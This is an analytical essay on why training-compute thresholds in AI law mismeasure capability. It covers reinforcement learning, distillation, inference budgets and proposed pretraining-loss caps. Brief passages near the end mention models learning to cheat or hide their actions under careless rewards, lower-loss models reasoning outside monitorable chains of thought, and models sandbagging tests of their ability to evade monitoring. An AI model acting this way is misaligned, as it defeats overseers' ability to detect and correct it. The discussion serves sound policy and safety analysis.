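The multipliers for architectures, optimizers and datasets all describe pretraining. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. The standard official count adds pretraining and post-training FLOP with equal weight, so at that time it mostly measured pretraining.

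The article gives three reasons why this sum has become a worse guide to capability. A FLOP adds more capability in some stages of training than in others. Developers also use compute in ways the sum leaves out, such as running a large model to teach a small one. And a model's capability in use depends on its tools and on how long it reasons, neither of which changes its training compute. Lawmakers could account for better pretraining alone by revising their thresholds from time to time, but researchers know little about how much the newer methods contribute or how they interact.

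### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare a FLOP of reinforcement learning with a FLOP of pretraining, evaluators need a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would improve results as much as a given technique does. An evaluator measures a model trained with C FLOP, applies the technique, and measures it again. If a model without the technique would need C′ FLOP to reach the improved score, then

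compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

This is almost a compute multiplier, with the untreated model's training method as the reference recipe, except that C leaves out the compute used by the technique itself. If a technique has a gain of 9 and adds 10% to training compute, the multiplier is 9 ÷ 1.1, or about 8.2.

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to published results for techniques that developers use after pretraining. Most had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning they needed typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

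| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Running a model as an agent that tests and revises its code | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80× |
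| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |

Many of the gains are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had to look for a larger model that the improved one had beaten. For example, the tool-using model took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and outscored GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much. When they extrapolated instead, they got some results they considered implausible, such as a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark from combining cleaned data with a majority vote over many answers.

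The gains also vary widely between tasks. Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 on that skill and none on many standard language benchmarks. A gain can also be very large because extra pretraining hardly helps with a task, so that matching even a modest improvement would take a huge amount of it. If the original model cannot do the task at all, as with some of the agents that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, there is no meaningful gain to calculate.

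These figures describe models from 2020 to 2023, but their main lesson for regulators still holds. Someone with a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's budget can greatly improve a finished model in one field while staying far below the European one-third threshold.

### What a FLOP of reinforcement learning buys

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in text before answering. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built it from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on hard school mathematics, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would barely have changed the scores. Under the official method of adding up training compute, o1 would still count as at most 1.1 times GPT-4o.

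Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts such jumps into equivalent training compute. It fits a curve of benchmark score against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models, and estimates from it that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. A similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a multiple between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

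Reasoning models gain partly from training and partly from writing much more text when they answer. Epoch AI separated the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and found that they contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, an equal split of a ninefold gain is threefold from training and threefold from longer reasoning.

These figures give a rough exchange rate between reinforcement learning and pretraining compute. If o1's reinforcement learning used 0.1C and had the same effect as raising pretraining from C to 3C, each FLOP of it was equivalent to 20 FLOP of pretraining. If it used 0.2C, which Epoch AI gives elsewhere as the likely upper limit for such models, the rate falls to 10. Attributing the whole ninefold gain to reinforcement learning would raise the rate to between 40 and 80.

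Writing a weight of 20 for reinforcement learning into a regulation would be a bad idea, because that figure is an average over o1's small amount of reinforcement learning, and additional FLOP may add much less capability. If a developer split 10²⁶ FLOP evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the weighted total would be about 10²⁷, but nobody has shown that such a model would match one pretrained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

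The rate also depends on the task. Reasoning models did no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing. Gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer and reward the model for getting it right.

How much a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds to a model's capability also depends on earlier training, so a law cannot fix its value in advance. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compared ways to spend a fixed amount of compute on small models solving artificial reasoning problems. Spending some of it on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026),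 models of the same size with more pretraining did better after fine-tuning and so started reinforcement learning from a higher level.

The FLOP are also harder to count in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. The model writes many attempts at a task, software or another model scores them, and the developer then updates the parameters using some or all of the attempts. Suppose a model with 10¹¹ parameters writes 10¹² tokens, a judge of the same size reads them all, and the developer trains on a tenth of the tokens. Writing and judging take 2 × 10²³ FLOP each, and the update takes 6 × 10²², so a count limited to the update would miss 87% of the compute.

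Epoch AI notes that official counts leave out the compute for building and running reward models, which judge a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Researchers can include it without much difficulty. For example, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute for evaluating rewards when it compares ways to divide a roughly fixed compute budget.

### How large the share has become

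Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. It thought reinforcement learning might soon take up most of the training compute of frontier models. At those rates, reasoning training that started at 10% of pretraining compute would have matched it within about four to seven months, and a year after that would have been at least 50 times as large. No developer could afford that, so the growth must have slowed sharply.

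The current share is unclear because the leading laboratories keep the split secret, and the later evidence is indirect. OpenAI shifted towards post-training with GPT-5 and used less total training compute, a drop that Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably not repeat. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models on three of four capability measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The report also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so their separate contributions cannot be determined from the trend.

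Developers may also have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. The index alone cannot show which explanation is right. If nostalgebraist's is, an industry-wide weight based on OpenAI's 2024 models would have overrated Anthropic's models from the same period.

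Reinforcement learning's share of training compute is still worth knowing, and a single total doesn't show it. If developers reported compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, and included the compute for attempts and reward models, regulators could revise the exchange rate between the two later.

### Distillation

A developer can train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary pretraining shows a model only which token came next. A teacher can also supply the probabilities it gave to all the other tokens, so the student learns which alternatives were nearly right and which were nonsense. Or the teacher can write explanations and worked solutions for the student to imitate. Either way, extracting patterns from trillions of tokens already took a lot of compute when the teacher was trained, and the student only has to copy the results.

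DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of the teacher's compute. Davidson and colleagues' table also includes a distilled model, Orca, which has 13 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it with about 8 × 10²² FLOP, then used another 2 × 10²¹ to fine-tune it on explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, which Davidson and colleagues estimate took 10 times as much compute, though the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 24 times.

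The model in the earlier example has 10¹¹ parameters and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. Suppose a teacher model generated a tenth of those tokens. The teacher uses 5 × 10¹¹ parameters per token and took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating those 10¹² tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What counts towards the student | Total (FLOP) | Thresholds exceeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own training only | 6 × 10²⁴ | none |
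| Its own training and the teacher's writing | 7 × 10²⁴ | none |
| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | EU |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | EU and California |

Most policies leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The EU's count does include the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the revoked US executive order's did not. Counting generation still omits the teacher's training, but it can raise the total substantially when there is a lot of synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, generation took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case.

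Adding all of the teacher's compute to the student's total fixes that omission but causes a worse problem. A tiny model that sorts emails would count as a frontier model if its developer had used a frontier model to label its training examples. A company that buys access to a teacher usually cannot find out how much compute training the teacher took. If the teacher was itself distilled from another model, the regulator would also have to decide how far back to count.

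Adding a share of the teacher's compute avoids the extremes, but someone has to choose the share. In the example, the share is a tenth because the teacher generated a tenth of the training tokens. That rule is easy to apply, but it counts a token of expert chemistry reasoning the same as a token of small talk. Dividing the teacher's compute among all its students would be worse, because a developer could lower every student's count by training more students.

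Testing the student and converting its score into effective compute is more accurate, because the score reflects whatever the student inherited from the teacher. If the example model's gain were 10, like Orca's, it would count as 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This method would require no information about the teacher, but the regulator would have to wait for the finished model. Before training, a plain count that includes the compute the teacher used to write training data is still useful.

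### A curve instead of a score

A model's score also depends on how much compute its user uses for inference. Davidson and colleagues describe an extreme case from the coding system AlphaCode. A version with 300 million parameters that made a million attempts at each problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters that made 1,000 attempts, even though the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. If the attempts were equally long, the smaller version made up for this with roughly 33 times as much inference compute per problem.

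Developers also make the opposite trade, using more compute in training to save it later. According to Patel and Han, frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained", meaning that developers train them on far more text for their size than would make the best use of training compute alone. The models are smaller as a result, so reinforcement learning and everyday use both take less compute. Overtraining lowers the multiplier because it raises the raw FLOP count for a given quality, but it also reduces the compute needed to run many copies of the finished model.

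An evaluator who wants a single figure has to pick a point on the curve. A fixed budget, such as $10 or 100,000 tokens per task, is cheap to test and treats all models alike. But the models' ranking can depend on the budget. Suppose model A scores 40 at 1,000 tokens and gains 5 points for every tenfold increase, while model B starts at 30 and gains 10. A leads at 10,000 tokens, they tie at 100,000, and B leads at a million.

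It also matters whether the budget is in tokens or dollars. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices for AI services and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half in a year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. A $10 budget therefore buys more tokens every year, but not necessarily more completed tasks.

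An evaluator could instead keep spending until the score stops rising. The resulting score comes closest to what a determined, well-funded attacker could achieve, so this method suits rules about catastrophic misuse. But it is expensive, and the score may still be rising when the money runs out.

In 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, proposed a more practical stopping point called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement on a task. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a March 2026 record. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

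METR then ran six agents, spending more than $10,000 in total, and estimated their horizons at between zero and $3,000. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-ran their final programs, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements and had horizons in the thousands of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures are out of date.

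In most of the runs, 70% to 90% of the cost was for experiments run on chips that the agents controlled, and the rest was for the agents' reasoning. A regulator who counted only inference tokens would have missed most of the compute behind the results. METR says its set-up was probably wasteful, but any agent that does AI research will need to run experiments.

The expenditure horizon has limits as a regulatory measure. It needs a task with a continuous score and a known price for human work, and these are hard to get for building a weapon or attacking a power grid. It is also undefined once an agent gives better results than humans for the same money at every budget, which is when a regulator would be most concerned.

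Choosing a budget is even harder when a developer runs many copies. At the same efficiency, the cluster that trained the example model in 17 days could use it to generate 20 million tokens per second, enough for 200,000 copies writing 100 tokens per second each, although chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text. A company running 200,000 copies poses very different risks from a user running one copy of the same model, so the total compute used to run the model is better attributed to the operator than included in the model's score.

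Doubling spending by running a second copy of an agent also does not double the progress. METR compares an agent looking for improvements to someone picking apples who can reach only the lower branches. A second run of the same agent mostly finds improvements that the first has already found.

On December 5, 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. They were trying to explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026 while capability indices kept to their earlier trend (their research note is summarised in Swedish in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A model that made better use of long answers could score higher on indices that don't limit output length, even if its pretraining loss hardly changed. GPT-4o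 and o3, for example, had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

The three researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If they are right, evaluators cannot correct a score for inference spending with one standard factor, because the slope of the curve differs between models. Evaluators would need to measure each model at least twice, with a small budget and with a large one. In the example above, these measurements would show that A is ahead in short answers and that B gains twice as much from longer ones.

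### Are training-compute thresholds obsolete?

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that reasoning models undermine laws based on the scale of pretraining. The EU's threshold applies to the "cumulative compute used for" a model's training, and Caputo thought regulators would have to interpret that phrase very broadly to cover the sources of new capabilities. He also expected many more companies to reach the frontier without large-scale pretraining, so regulators could no longer monitor just a few.

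Part of his case rested on reports in late 2024 that larger pretraining runs had disappointed the leading companies. That slowdown did not last. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining is clearly still a source of progress. But the faster fall in loss does not show that the FLOP count has become a better guide, because better algorithms and data could also have caused it.

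The opposing case is that a threshold is needed only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, recommends testing every model above a compute threshold and restricting only those that prove dangerous. Without such a filter, every start-up would have to pay for tests that only large companies can easily afford. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be applied only after release. If reinforcement learning or inference becomes important, lawmakers can count that compute too, or extend the rule to models that perform as well as those above the threshold.

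The article proposed a threshold between GPT-4 and the expected level of GPT-5, and assumed that the most capable models would continue to be those with the most training compute. That assumption has held up badly for individual models such as GPT-5 and most of the Claude models of 2026.

Training compute has been a more reliable way to identify frontier companies than frontier models. A threshold too high to cover GPT-5 would still have covered OpenAI because of GPT-4.5, and Nesov's estimates put Anthropic's largest models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also expects frontier capabilities to keep coming from the developers who spend the most on compute. A large training run remains good evidence that a company is at the frontier, even if its most capable model came from a smaller run. Miscounting reinforcement learning would therefore matter less under a rule that covers all of such a company's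 models.

That would not help when a company starts from someone else's model. The reinforcement learning that raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% used only about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. Suppose another company did the same to a downloaded model that had taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. It would use 8 × 10²³ FLOP of its own, and the combined total would be less than half the European threshold. If the compute-equivalent gain were 10, the result would perform like a model pretrained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold, even though the company had never carried out a large training run.

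## Could pretraining loss replace compute as the measure?

A FLOP count needs a multiplier because it measures only how much compute a developer used. Pretraining loss already reflects the multiplier because it measures the result of using that compute. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and agree on limits. Anthropic responded twelve days later with its own loss data and three objections.

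### Why loss needs no multiplier

The scaling law gives the reference recipe's loss as E + G/C^γ. A recipe with a multiplier of m reaches the loss that the reference recipe would reach with m times as much compute:

L = E + G/(mC)^γ

Loss depends on raw compute, C, and the multiplier, m, only through their product, which is effective compute. The example model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a multiplier of 4 therefore has the same loss as a reference model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator could find the loss that matches this level once, and then cover every model with that loss or a lower one. Developers would not have to reveal their FLOP counts or recipes.

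Measuring loss also takes little compute. Running a model with 10¹¹ parameters on ten million tokens of test text takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a three-millionth of the example model's training compute. Developers can predict a large run's loss from smaller runs and track it during training, so a loss limit would keep some of the advance warning that makes raw compute attractive to lawmakers. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

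The drawback is that readers can't interpret a loss figure without knowing which text the model was tested on. The same model has different losses on poetry and computer code, whereas 10²⁵ FLOP is always the same number of operations.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly use the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are two forms of the same task, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*. If a model gives the next token probability p, a program can use the model to store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/8 takes about 3 bits. The loss is the average of these lengths, apart from the base of the logarithm, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into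 a smaller file.

OpenAI's test text is code from its own codebase. The code is not on the internet, so a model cannot have memorised it from there. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a member of OpenAI's staff called it "a very good held out" and mentioned a joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss to the probability the model typically gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

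| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The steps look small, but the model at 0.76 could compress the test code into a file 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 could.

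Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. This is stricter than a legal compute threshold such as the European one, which a developer can cross if it takes on more duties. A developer that reached a loss limit would have to stop improving its pretrained models. Developers would then improve their models mainly in ways that the measure leaves out, so omissions matter more under a cap than in a rule that only decides which models need testing.

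*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that he names himself. Losses are hard to compare across laboratories. They are not tied to evaluations that a developer could act on, since a loss of 0.76 does not show whether a model can attack a power grid. They leave out advances made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach.

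The unknown floor is the irreducible loss, E, from the scaling law. If E is 0.3 on OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.71 removes 11% of the reducible loss, but if E is 0.6, the same fall removes 31% and is a far bigger achievement. The designers of a series of limits spaced 0.05 apart therefore would not know whether each step required modest or enormous progress.

Outsiders also can't convert OpenAI's losses into effective compute without knowing the floor, E. If E is 0 and γ is 0.05, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 means 37 times as much effective compute. Raising E to 0.3 gives about 280 times, and then doubling γ reduces that to 17. OpenAI could narrow the range by fitting a curve to a reference recipe's losses on the same code. A cap doesn't need this conversion, but a law that set its threshold in effective FLOP would.

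Predicting abilities from loss is even harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is such a forecast, and past forecasts give little reason to trust it.

### The steep fall in 2026

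METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models against their release dates and fitted a line with one bend. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. To get from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, OpenAI would need more than three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

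Thirteen data points are few for fitting a line with a bend, and Techkoll reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on how METR fits the trend. The direction of the change is much less doubtful. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining still has room to improve.

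If a developer kept the same recipe and multiplied its compute by the same factor every year, the reducible loss would shrink by the same percentage each year, so each fall would be smaller than the last. OpenAI's loss instead fell by more each year. Either its compute began to grow faster, its recipe began to improve faster, or both. The loss alone doesn't show which, because it combines C and m in one number.

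One possible cause of the fall METR measured is that AI now does much of the research. This is the most worrying explanation for safety, because better models would then help develop their successors faster. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. The fall came earlier, so his forecast doesn't explain it.

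Evidence from Anthropic is hard to assess. In October 2026, METR's staff had extensive access to the company to judge how much AI was speeding up its research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the evidence.

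A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI applied a backlog of human research all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's line. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, so it also had chips available for larger runs once it solved the problem. The next big improvement came five or six months later, which is enough time for one or more further scale-ups if the largest runs take three or four months, as outsiders usually estimate. gw considers this the default explanation, without claiming to have proved it, and faults METR for leaving it out.

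Part of the fall could also come from how loss is measured. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph does not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a piece of code into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, for a total loss of 273. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 280 longer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss of 273 ÷ 280, or 0.975 per token. The model would appear worse by 0.065, nearly as much as METR's line falls between 2022 and early 2026.

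An uncorrected tokenizer change could have hidden real progress in the flat years and exaggerated the contrast with 2026. The later fall came almost two years after GPT-4o, so a tokenizer change could have caused it only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. Another criticism is that recent models train on more code, so their loss may fall faster on code than on other text. Mowshowitz doubts that artefacts explain the shape.

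The backlog explanation fits the evidence best. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. A backlog would produce this pattern of a long stall followed by a jump. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Techkoll reports METR's view that this difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A problem with OpenAI's test set alone would not explain a speed-up at Anthropic. The backlog explanation does not rule out help from AI, which might also have contributed at both companies.

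### Loss and capability moved at different times

Loss looks like a poor stand-in for capability because the two did not speed up together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That was in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to drop steeply in 2026, neither that index nor METR's own capability index changed slope at a similar time.

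Reasoning models explain most of the first mismatch, because neither post-training nor writing out a chain of reasoning lowers the base model's loss. METR's suggestion that models differ in how well they use long answers may explain the second. Capability gains may also come later, since OpenAI can apply reinforcement learning to its better base models for months after pretraining.

The problem could also lie in the indices. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A benchmark that the best models nearly always pass cannot show a jump in capability. Loss can keep showing improvement until models approach the lowest loss achievable, and Lorica notes that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

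### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's reply of December 4 included Anthropic's loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the scores of the same models on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
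| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

His first objection is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, and o3 scores another 6.5 points higher with almost no change in loss. The gaps are smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

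A legal threshold set at a pretraining loss of 0.90 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, the more capable model. A compute threshold fails in the same way, covering GPT-4.5 but missing the more capable GPT-5. A loss threshold would also miss a company that adds reinforcement learning to a downloaded model.

Loss is still informative about capability when post-training is similar. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher, and neither is a reasoning model. But the capability gain from a given fall in loss isn't constant. If every 0.028 fall added 10 points, the decline in loss since February 2026 would imply a gain of about 56 points a year, more than three times the yearly rise that Epoch AI has measured on its own index for frontier models in the reasoning era.

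Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the measured loss by choosing different training data or formatting the test differently. Any measure with consequences would have this problem in some form.

The third is that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. A carelessly designed reward can teach a model to cheat or to hide what it is doing. A cap could make this worse by freeing compute for reinforcement learning. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer needs only a third as many FLOP to reach the same loss and can use the rest.

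On the other hand, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that models built from lower-loss bases can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Many safety teams rely on reading that reasoning to catch models planning something harmful, so a limit on how low loss can go might help keep models easier to monitor. The evidence is a strong correlation, and other differences between newer and older models, including architecture, could contribute to it. Still, the finding gives loss a more direct connection to one specific danger than a FLOP count has.

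Kaplan proposed tracking several numbers instead of one: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic had already published related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

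These measures are closer to what regulators worry about, and they would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but they are much harder to turn into a limit. The AECI's interval for Claude Mythos 5.1 runs from 158 to 169, which is wide enough to make a cap at 165 unenforceable. A model that can evade monitoring may also be able to do badly on purpose in a test of that ability. METR could publish its broad conclusions about the pace of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, but not most of the evidence that mattered. A loss limit has none of these difficulties, because loss can be measured precisely and the model only has to predict text.

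Loss would work best as an addition for a regulator who already uses compute as a first filter. It would catch an efficient developer whose FLOP count is misleadingly low, but the regulator would still need capability tests to catch a model like o3.

### How much would a cap slow progress?

The Kaplan pairs show that models can improve at constant loss, but not how fast they improve in general. On November 30, 2026, Vladimir Ivanov published an estimate of that rate for models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can run the base versions of these models and measure their loss, which they can't do with closed models such as GPT-6.

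Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text from after every model's training data ended, and adjusted the results so that they did not depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted a simple equation:

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

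The coefficient c, the yearly gain in capability among models with equal loss, is an estimated 6.9 index points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

The equation fits well, with an R² of 0.90. Ivanov repeated the analysis with losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the result hardly changed. That weakens the criticism that OpenAI's choice of code distorts its curve, at least for open-weight models. When he restricted the analysis to one lab's models, the estimate moved more, but 52% stayed within the error range.

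If the result held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A capped industry would still improve by 6.9 index points a year, slightly faster than the 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Since a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 9 points, 6.9 points a year is equivalent to a sixfold yearly rise in effective compute, and a loss measure would not capture any of it.

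Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate transfers, and it could be wrong in either direction. Under a cap, companies would move money and talent from pretraining to post-training, so capability at fixed loss would probably rise faster than it does today. That is why he calls a halving the most that a cap could achieve. On the other hand, some of the gains at fixed loss in open-weight models may come from training on the outputs of stronger closed models, and the companies at the frontier have no stronger model to train on. The sample is also small and spans only 18 months, when reasoning methods were new and improving quickly.

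### The case for a cap anyway

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They examined a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies would not train any model to a lower loss than today's models for at least the next few months. They concluded that this limit would be worth having, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI.

They consider the neglect of post-training the most serious of Pachocki's four weaknesses. Today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems despite the cap. If so, halving the rate of progress would only delay the outcome. The other weaknesses worry them less. They think a competent third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set, and that there is less need to know which loss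 is dangerous, or how low loss can go, because there are good reasons to slow down now.

Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would spot such a crude trick, but they expect subtler ones, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a change to the training method counts as cheating.

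Their other addition is what they call an overhang, meaning algorithmic progress that companies have discovered but are not allowed to use. If researchers keep improving training efficiency by 3× to 10× a year during a one-year cap, each company ends the year with an unused efficiency gain of that size. When the cap ends, or one company breaks it, a single training run could recover much of the year's lost progress. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods, which would help developers who never agreed to the cap.

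Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang makes a cap harmful only if the faster progress after the cap is lifted outweighs the time gained while it was in place. Companies might also lift the cap gradually, or never. They argue that the proposal is incomplete because it neglects post-training, but that further limits could be added once a first standard is agreed. They would support the cap much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

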